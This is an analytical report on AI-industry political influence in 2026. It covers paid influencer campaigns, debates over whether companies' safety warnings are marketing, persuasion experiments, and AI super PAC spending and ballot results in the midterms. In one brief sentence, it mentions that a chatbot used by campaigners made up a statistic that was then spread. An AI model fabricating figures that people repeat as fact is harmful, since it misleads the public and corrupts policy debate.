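Build American AI joined the dispute on 31 August 2026 with a campaign that began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions on advertising, local organising and research, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group said America could lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment. It praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use, though he had also paused new connections to the grid. In Quinnipiac's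 poll, opponents of data centres chose electricity costs more often than any other objection, so the group was conceding the public's main complaint and offering a remedy.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI has also paid people who already have an audience, as WIRED magazine revealed in May 2026. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of WIRED's findings, describes two phases of the campaign.

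In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American technology. On 1 April, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, called for investment in American technology to keep creating jobs in the country and give everyone a bright future. She marked the post as an advertisement, but WIRED found no mention of who had paid for it. The post now names Build American AI as a partner. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes similar posts that linked American AI to family routines and personal productivity.

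The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese progress as a threat. Build American AI paid 5 cents per view for ordinary advertisements, so a video would need about 100,000 views to be as cheap. In the sample script, the speaker says she has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and she fears it could get her data, her children's data and American jobs. The agencies suggested that influencers say such lines while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

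The argument about China may be sound, and its supporters say the competition is real. The problem is that the script presents a paid message as the speaker's own discovery. One test of a reasonable response is whether people discount claims from an interested party, and they can't do that if they don't know the party is involved. Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the scheme targeted left-leaning audiences while a Republican operative answered questions about it.

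A second investigation found a larger operation on the political right. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, Philip Dowdell identified over 80 influencers on X whom the marketing firm Urban Legend had probably paid to promote articles about AI. Few of the posts disclosed any payment, but one that did so named Build American AI.

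Dowdell inferred the payments from the links in the posts. Each link takes the reader to the article through an intermediate web address that contains a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the final addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and the firm promised creators fees for results such as clicks in a 2023 version of its terms. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links publicly invited others to sign up and get paid. This is good evidence of a commercial arrangement, but it doesn't identify the client behind each campaign. Urban Legend declined to comment.

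Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns against the AI industry, so it had a reason to emphasise the most embarrassing examples, but not all of its findings fit a simple story about the industry. Of at least two dozen campaigns on AI, the most common kinds attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on China and AI chips, including sales by the chipmaker Nvidia. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Some influencers were probably paid to defend selling chips to China, even though others took money to warn that China might win the AI race.

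### Attacks on "doomers", and the industry's defence

Some of the articles in Dowdell's investigation attacked "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who warn of catastrophe. Government officials have used the same approach. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety work.

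The industry groups say they are answering false claims. When Build American AI launched, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". They had also told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow down AI, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Build American AI defended the data-centre campaign by saying that "the loudest and most extreme voices" should not decide America's future.

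Campaigners do spread some false claims, such as the statistic that one of their chatbots made up. A campaign against misinformation should identify such claims and show why they are false, but the influencer scripts and sign-up advertisements make a separate case about China and jobs. The Data Center Coalition's claim about energy costs is closer to a correction because it responds to a common complaint, but experts dispute it.

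Public First Action also simplifies its message. Its spokesman told The New Republic that a few billionaires should not decide the future of AI, and the group presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech". Transformer points out that the group's only disclosed donor is Anthropic, a technology company then worth $380 billion.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

In September 2026 the most prominent warnings about AI came from inside the industry. OpenAI said on 9 September that AI improving itself without human involvement "is not happening today", and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to restrain development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI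 Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* reports that in October Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Despite the endorsement, he said there was "a lot of daylight" between his company and Anthropic on regulation, and he rejected the idea that a single laboratory should control the technology to keep it safe. Somebody who followed only Altman could have heard within a few weeks that AI companies should slow down and that people should tolerate more risk. One person can hold both views, but they are very different messages to give the public.

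OpenAI's call for binding rules is also hard to reconcile with its president Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future, a group that backs opponents of restrictions. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which was formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI doesn't mean being against regulation, and Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework.

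### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics who call the companies' warnings marketing make at least three different arguments, which lead to different predictions.

| Argument | Who makes it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A product that could end the world sounds powerful | Sceptics whom ControlAI met in its briefings | Warnings attract customers or investors, and companies drop them when they become expensive |
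| Fear leads to rules that keep out competitors | David Sacks and Andrew Ferguson, officials under Trump | Leading companies favour rules that newcomers can't afford |
| Talk of catastrophe hides present harms | AlgorithmWatch | Companies oppose or ignore rules on present harms |

The first argument does not fit the advertising business well. Marketing Brew lists news about AI causing mass extinction among the reasons the public has become more sceptical, and the agencies want to calm people. But a warning that puts off customers may still impress investors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

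According to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September 2026, when companies discussed working together on safety, Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said their plans sounded like "moat digging", or building defences against rivals. He also said he would be suspicious of any request for an exemption from competition law.

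Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, replied that his company needed no exemption and that airlines also cooperate on safety. This answers the complaint about competition law, but strict rules could still protect the leading companies. The rules OpenAI proposed would apply to the most advanced systems, so the leaders would bear the costs first. A small start-up would bear none until it caught up, but it might then struggle to pay for the tests and audits. Consistent with this argument, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, is a major funder of the campaign against strict rules. But it has also invested in OpenAI, so it stands to gain if rules protect the leaders.

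Sacks has his own interests in this dispute. He served an administration that wants light regulation, and Model Republic connects some of the influencer campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to him.

The third argument has some evidence against it. On the day OpenAI warned about self-improving AI, it also announced its support for four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. One of the four would protect children who use chatbots, and a company that warned of catastrophe only to distract from present harms would have had no reason to back it. But this is a single example, and a company gives up little by supporting a bill.

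If AI companies took actions that hurt their own business, that would be better evidence of their sincerity than David Krueger's point that the fear of extinction predates the companies. A company that pauses training or shelves a finished model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a lot to give up for publicity. It might still be acting only to avoid lawsuits after an accident, but that selfish motive would also mean it believed the danger was real.

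Delaying a sale of shares would also be costly. NDTV Profit reported in September that OpenAI had held off on plans to sell shares in 2026 as Altman warned about safety. The delay counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to attract investors, unless the company had other reasons to wait. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI was still preparing for a sale.

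## Experiments on company arguments and on who delivers them

The industry's advertisements and influencer campaigns show which arguments companies think will work. Researchers can randomly vary the argument and the speaker to test whether these arguments do work, and whether people would resist them if they knew who had paid.

### Good and bad news about AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the argument and its source in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific and randomly divided into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. Two other groups read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.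 One version of each text cited a scientist or a scientific study, and the other cited a news article. The control group read nothing.

The table shows how far each text moved answers from those of the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Opinion | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment is positive | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity is positive | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
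| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| The government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| I will use chatbots more | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Both texts changed views of AI's environmental effect about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The results on regulation are also less certain than they look, because Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the direction they had predicted in advance. The effect of the bad news was statistically significant (*p* = 0.027), but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. For the good news, the two-sided figure would be about 0.14, which is only weak evidence that a favourable message reduces support for regulation.

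Good news about buildings also did little to improve people's view of AI's effect on humanity. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −4.5 to +8.1 points, so a small improvement is possible. A company that advertises one benefit of AI may therefore win support for that use without calming people's larger worries. But the good news covered only buildings, while the bad news covered AI in general, so the comparison is not quite fair. Good news about AI in general might have had broader effects.

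It made almost no difference whether the message came from a news article or from scientists. Good news improved views of AI's environmental effect by 20.7 points when it came from a news article and 20.4 when it came from scientists. The source significantly affected only one of 14 outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and chance could easily produce one such result. However, the news and scientist versions differed by only a few words, and neither journalists nor scientists had a product to sell. People may respond to journalists and scientists alike and still discount the same claim from OpenAI.

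### Arguments about China, innovation and jobs

An older experiment tested the argument that the United States must beat China. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The survey included the experiment, which the Centre for the Governance of AI describes in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

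Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. The control group read nothing more, while three other groups of about 500 people each read an additional text. One group read a call for heavy investment to stay ahead, with a quote from a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The other two read the same warning that a race could end in catastrophic accidents, followed by a quote from either Elon Musk, on the danger of a third world war, or the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also said that well-managed AI could do good. The percentages below are sums of answers in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

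| Further argument | Agree the US should invest more in military AI | Disagree | Agree the US should work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risk of war, with Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk of war, with Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The call to stay ahead did not measurably raise support for military AI, though with groups of this size, its true effect could be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5. All participants had already read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of a further argument. Many people also already saw China as strong in AI. In another part of the survey, 53% rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% for American research.

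Only the text quoting Musk had a clear effect. The centre reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share who agreed fell by only 3 points and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The 27% probably compares average scores on a scale from −2 to 2, where the control group's average was low enough for a small change to be a large fraction of it. The text quoting Hawking contained the same warning but had no such effect. People may have responded to Musk himself, or his prediction of world war may have alarmed them more than Hawking's mixture of fear and hope.

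Companies have since used the race argument openly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". America's New Majority Project found a much larger effect than the 2018 experiment did, but without a control group. It asked about developing AI quickly, while the 2018 experiment asked about military spending, so neither shows how the argument affects support for safety rules.

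Most newer evidence on the race argument comes from polls that ask people to choose between goals. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that people also value US leadership in AI when asked about it alone. The argument probably appeals most to Republicans, since Pew Research Center found that 54% of them considered AI leadership important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Because these polls only measure preferences, they can't show whether hearing the argument changed anyone's mind.

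The closest test of the innovation argument is Lundgren and Tallberg's choice experiment, in which people preferred proposals for safety to proposals to promote innovation. The experiment varied a policy's aim without arguing for it, so a persuasive advertisement for innovation might do better. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. An innovation message might therefore work best on people with more influence than the average voter.

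Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. This correlation may help a company choose its audience, but it doesn't show that an argument for innovation would reduce anyone's concern.

The industry promises that AI will create jobs, but the evidence on jobs comes from testing the opposite message. Describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, according to an experiment by Heinrich and Witko cited in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). A promise of new jobs might lower that support, but people who already expect AI to reduce employment could also dismiss it.

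### How far people trust AI companies

People are probably more likely to accept a company's argument if they trust the company. Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018, 44% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest. About 41% had that much confidence in technology companies to manage AI, compared with 26% for the federal government. Confidence was lower when the survey named a specific company, ranging from 21% for Facebook to 38% for Microsoft. A message from "American technology" may therefore persuade more people than one from a particular firm.

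More recent polls used different questions, so they can't show whether trust has fallen, but they show widespread suspicion. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances and making tasks simpler. Many people must have credited the companies with both good and selfish motives, so they might accept an advertisement about new medicines even from a company they distrust.

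In September, 73% of Americans thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, so at least 42% (73 + 69 − 100) had followed that news and still thought the companies had done too little. They may still have believed the warnings, because a company that asks for more oversight implies that its own precautions are not enough.

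### Does trust in companies reduce support for regulation?

If trust makes people accept company arguments, those who trust AI companies should be less keen on restrictions. Studies disagree on whether they are.

| Study | People | Policy | Link with trust in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 data | 2,000 Americans | Developing AI | None found |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2023 data | 1,099 Americans | Slowing AI development | More trust, less support |
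| Bullock and colleagues, 2023 data | 1,099 Americans | Banning some advanced AI | None after adjusting for perceived risk |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025 data | 14,239 people in seven countries | Regulating AI | None found |

The studies asked about different policies, which may explain much of their disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and someone can trust OpenAI and still say yes, as OpenAI itself does. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing development, which threatens the companies more, so trust in them should matter more. The study also measured trust differently, averaging answers on whether people trusted AI companies, whether the makers of language models put safety before profit, and whether an AI's creators could control all its future versions. The last question is close to asking whether AI is dangerous, and people who think it is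 safe have less reason to want it slowed down.

The studies also treated perceived risk differently. In Bullock and colleagues' analysis, people one standard deviation above average in trust were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI. The difference shrank to 0.14 after the researchers adjusted for how risky people thought AI was. If trust reduces support for regulation partly by making AI seem safer, this adjustment removes part of trust's real effect. Lundgren and Tallberg made a similar adjustment, so they may have missed such an effect.

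None of these studies shows that trust in AI companies changes people's views on regulation. People who dislike government rules may trust companies for that reason. Zhang and Dafoe also did not plan their analysis in advance. At most, the studies suggest that trust may matter for people's views on slowing AI down, and that people who trust the industry don't necessarily oppose regulation.

### Influence without trust

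A distrusted company can avoid that distrust by having someone else make its argument. In Zaller's terms, hiding the sponsor may raise acceptance of a message without changing how many people receive it. Suppose a video reaches half the public, and 4% of viewers accept its argument when they know an AI company paid for it, but 10% accept it when they think the speaker came up with it herself. Hiding the sponsor would then raise the share of the public whose views change from 2% to 5%.

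Industry groups pay for influencer messages whose viewers may not know the sponsor, but these campaigns don't show whether hiding the sponsor makes the messages more persuasive. The indirect evidence is mixed. Some people discount a speaker who has a stake in the issue, as conservatives in the Engagious groups did with company chiefs. But in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, changing the speaker made little difference. If that holds for companies too, hiding the sponsor adds little persuasive effect. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't include a speaker with an obvious stake.

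A company can also raise doubts in people who don't believe it. If it says that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, a listener may think the company is biased but still wonder whether campaigners have exaggerated. If she goes from supporting a safety law to being unsure about it, the company benefits, because without a law it can carry on as before.

The best evidence for this comes from the AI Impacts polls, in which most people who saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk. But researchers wrote those counterarguments, so the polls don't show what happens when they come from a company. Brodeur and colleagues found that all four of their texts made people feel less informed about AI and the environment. Yet those who read the bad news became, if anything, more supportive of regulation, so feeling less informed did not make them want to delay it. In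 the 2018 experiment, the share who answered "I don't know" on military investment was 12% to 13% in every group, though those texts were not meant to create doubt.

Telling the public that nobody knows what will happen could also work against a company, because it might make people want more caution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who found AI unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Doubt helps the industry only if people think that regulators, not companies, should have to prove their case first.

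Companies might do better to raise doubts about the government. Bullock and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, people who trusted the government more and thought it could regulate AI effectively were more supportive of slowing AI. A company could therefore weaken support for rules by arguing that officials would enforce them badly, even if nobody trusted the company. This is speculative, because the unadjusted correlation was close to zero and Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

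### An experiment with a real company message

Only two of these randomised experiments, the ones on the environment and China, gave people an argument that a company might use. Neither attributed the argument to a company or hid a sponsor, and both measured opinion only once, straight after people read the text.

A better experiment would give a random sample of the public the same short explanation of how AI might escape human control, then split them at random into seven groups. The control group would watch an unrelated video. Three groups would watch a video arguing that compulsory safety tests would cost jobs and let China take the lead, and three would watch one arguing that experts disagree and Congress should wait for better evidence. For each argument, one group would hear it from an AI company executive, one from an influencer who names the company as her sponsor, and one from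 the same influencer with no mention of a sponsor. After the study, the researchers would tell participants about any sponsorship.

Afterwards, participants would say whether they supported compulsory tests, how likely they thought AI was to escape control, how sure they were, and how much they trusted the speaker. If the influencer lowered support more when she didn't mention the sponsor, hiding the sponsor would have made her more persuasive. If the executive's video about expert disagreement lowered support even among a group that mostly distrusted him, that would be good evidence that a company can raise doubt without being trusted.

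Suppose 60% of one group supports the tests and 56% of another does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400 people.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Seven groups need 16,800 people. If three in ten drop out before a second survey a month later, the researchers must recruit 24,000.

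That second survey could miss a smaller, lasting effect. In the British chatbot experiments, roughly 40% of one model's effect remained after a month. If the same share of a 4-point effect remained here, detecting the 1.6-point difference would take about 15,000 people per group, or 105,000 in all. An experiment that large would be expensive but possible, given that the British experiments had 76,977 participants.

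## Ballot campaigns and the 2026 US elections

Ballot campaigns let researchers study advertising that leads up to a real vote, rather than to a questionnaire as in an experiment. When the issue itself is on the ballot, polls can also record what people thought before the advertisements began.

### Two votes on food labels

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have made companies label genetically modified food. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times put the measure ahead by 61% to 25%. Monsanto and other seed and food companies then paid for most of a campaign against it that cost about $46 million, while supporters spent about $9 million. Opponents argued in advertisements that the labels would raise grocery bills, invite lawsuits and exempt many products for no good reason. By late October the lead had shrunk to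 44% against 42%, and the measure lost by 51% to 49%.

In the September poll, 14% took neither side. Even if all of them had voted no, opposition would have reached only 39%. So if the poll was accurate and its sample resembled the people who voted, about 12 points of the final 51% came from people who had started out in favour. A labelling measure in Washington State similarly lost its lead a year later. Opponents spent about $22 million against supporters' $8 million, and the measure went from leading by 66% to 21% in September to losing by 51% to 49%.

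Nobody knows how these votes would have gone without the advertisements. Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches and people hear the objections, and many newspapers also opposed Proposition 37. Still, two such drops in support under heavy spending are decent evidence that paid arguments can change votes on a specific proposal, though much weaker evidence that they change opinion on the underlying issue. In a New York Times poll in 2013, 93% of Americans wanted companies to identify genetically modified food. The industry had apparently persuaded voters that these laws were bad without turning them against labeling in general.

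### Data centres on the ballot

The AI industry faced similar votes on 3 November 2026, in 41 local contests over data centres. The side against development won 40 of them. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centres and other projects.

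In 28 of these contests (the 27 and Harwood), the industry needed only a "no" vote, as the food companies had, but it won just one. The industry did campaign. Build American AI included Ohio in its data-centre campaign, but TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists an outright ban on construction there among the measures that passed. One likely reason the food companies did better is that few Californians had thought much about food labels before the 2012 campaign, whereas by late 2026 most Americans already had objections to data centres.

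The comparison is rough because there are no published polls from before these local campaigns and no totals for what each side spent. The advertisements may have shrunk some majorities without reversing them. Opponents also tend to put such measures on the ballot in places where they expect to win.

Plainly explaining the industry's case did not work well in focus groups that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal described to *Newsweek*. Some participants were unmoved on learning that data centres help to run GPS navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built. That was a sensible answer, because the explanation was true but gave no reason for new construction. Others had vaguer objections, calling the buildings "soulless" or wondering whether they would extend surveillance.

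These votes are weak evidence about whether people fear uncontrollable machines. TPM describes a survey of 1,000 adults that asked about opposition to data centres and let people answer in their own words. In their answers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

### The networks' results

Voters in the congressional races were choosing candidates, not voting directly on AI. Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, both spent heavily on these races. NDTV Profit published a count soon after the election.

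| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates for Congress it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including the Senate race in Mississippi. If its candidates win both, it will have won 43 of 48 races, or 90%. Spending totals depend on what they include. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The larger totals probably include state races and other costs.

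By success rate, Leading the Future did much better. Yet it was Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, who celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Success rates say little about influence, because a group can raise its own rate by choosing candidates who are going to win anyway. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have a 25% chance. The expected number of winners is

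40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.25 = 40.8,

so money that changed nothing could produce a record of 41 out of 48.

These probabilities are invented, but Leading the Future did favour safe seats. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on such seats, according to Stan. Sledge found shortly before the vote that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Backing a certain winner may earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI laws, but it can't show that the money won the seat.

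White's *Election results* counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and finds that the spenders achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the $133.8 million spent on those primaries was on the winning side, because some of the most expensive efforts failed.

### Competitive races and the national swing

Competitive races are a better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, examined the twelve that had a result by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of them. Across the twelve races, these groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

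Most of that was cryptocurrency money. More than $64 million of it went to the Senate race in Ohio, where the industry failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The AI money that White lists in the nine defeats adds up to about $7 million, and three of the nine involved none. In four others it came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Leading the Future's network appears in one race, in South Carolina, and Public First appears in another, a House race in Alabama where it had supported the Republican in the primary. White's figures are strong evidence that cryptocurrency companies spent badly, but they include too few AI-funded races to show much about AI money.

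Nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won races across the country. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Donald Trump in which the economy badly hurt his party. The *Scorecard* (2026) from PaidForPolitics, a website that uses federal filings, shows how the swing affected the parties' own super PACs.

| Super PAC | Party | Spending in decided general-election races | Share that backed winners |
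|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
| CLF | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |

In close races, a group's record mostly reflected which party it had backed, since Democratic advertisements can't have been 30 times as persuasive as Republican ones. This was true of the AI networks too. The Republicans Leading the Future backed lost close House races in North Carolina and Montana, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in his primary, won in Florida. Public First also did worse with Republicans than with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

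### The Bores primary

All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so a swing between parties can't decide the result. The networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

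Bores came second, which could mean that Leading the Future's $8 million worked or that Public First's $15 million failed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who favours AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash against the attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but Public First was also spending millions on Bores, and nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from that of the advertisements in his favour.

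The result is even weaker evidence of what voters thought of regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on data centres, so a voter who wanted strict AI rules could have chosen either man.

The attacks on Bores may have been meant mainly to deter other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If a legislator elsewhere quietly dropped a bill after seeing the attacks, that would not appear in any election result.

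The attack evidently did not deter other politicians. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to abandon an AI transparency bill, won his race the same week. In November, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The attack also cost Leading the Future a donation. Greg Brockman withdrew the second one he had promised amid strong objections from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit.

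### The South Carolina Senate race

The Leading the Future network spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, though NDTV Profit and White put the figure at about $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised phone-free schools and more protection for children online.

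Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Andrews won by at most 7 points, so the state shifted by 18 to 25 points between the two elections. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

His conclusion goes further than the result supports. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, where White lists no AI money, and in Kansas, where the total was only $81,000. Whatever won them those seats could also have won them South Carolina. Miller and colleagues also report that the money arrived in the final weeks, as the seat looked less and less safe. Donors who back candidates in trouble will have a poor record even if every advertisement helps a little. Graham might have lost by more without the money, or its link to the AI industry might have cost her votes, and we can't tell which from one result.

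### What the exit polls measured

In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

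Polls that made people choose between issues gave a very different impression. Echelon Insights asked voters for their top two issues in its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October. Buchanan gave Cygnal's post-election result to *Newsweek*.

| Poll | What voters had to say | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
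| Echelon Insights, June | Most important issue | 1%, and 3% as second choice |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News exit poll | Whether data centres were crucial or a major factor | 56% |

As in the surveys described earlier, the issue looks far less important when it competes with others. Many people had data centres in mind, but almost nobody voted mainly because of them. CNN's exit poll can't show how many voters put AI first, because they apparently couldn't choose it. *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (TheBlaze, 2026) reports the poll's shares for six top issues, from the economy at 39% to crime at 3%, and these add up to 100%.

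An issue can also matter to people without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

The TPM survey suggests that the issue may still have helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote, because 76% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 52% of Republicans. If the two parties were equal in size, Democrats would make up 59% of the opponents who belong to either party (76 out of 128). By comparison, 66% of opponents who named a House candidate chose the Democrat (48 out of 73). Opposition to data centres was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after adjusting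 for party, ideology and demographics, but the causation could run the other way. Trump praised data centres, and people who had already decided to vote against his party may have turned against them for that reason.

*Reason* suggests the issue could have mattered without giving either party an advantage, because candidates on both sides turned against data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". He later said the state would stop issuing permits, but still lost. If every candidate moves towards public opinion, that opinion affects policy but not who wins. *Reason* also cites figures posted on X showing that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements did worse than those who didn't, but candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to use the issue.

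Two-thirds of voters in the exit poll expected more harm than good from AI, but this doesn't show that opinion changed during the campaign. In the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls earlier in the year, 62% and 81% of people who took a side chose harm. If the exit poll offered only those two answers, its figure falls between the earlier ones. The exit poll also doesn't link voters' answers to the advertisements they had seen.

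### Changing outcomes and changing minds

Money is most likely to decide an election when voters know little about the candidates. According to UA.News, Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. Money from the other side may have changed the outcome of one primary. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, won narrowly with more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC. A small effect could have decided such a close race, but she might have won without the money.

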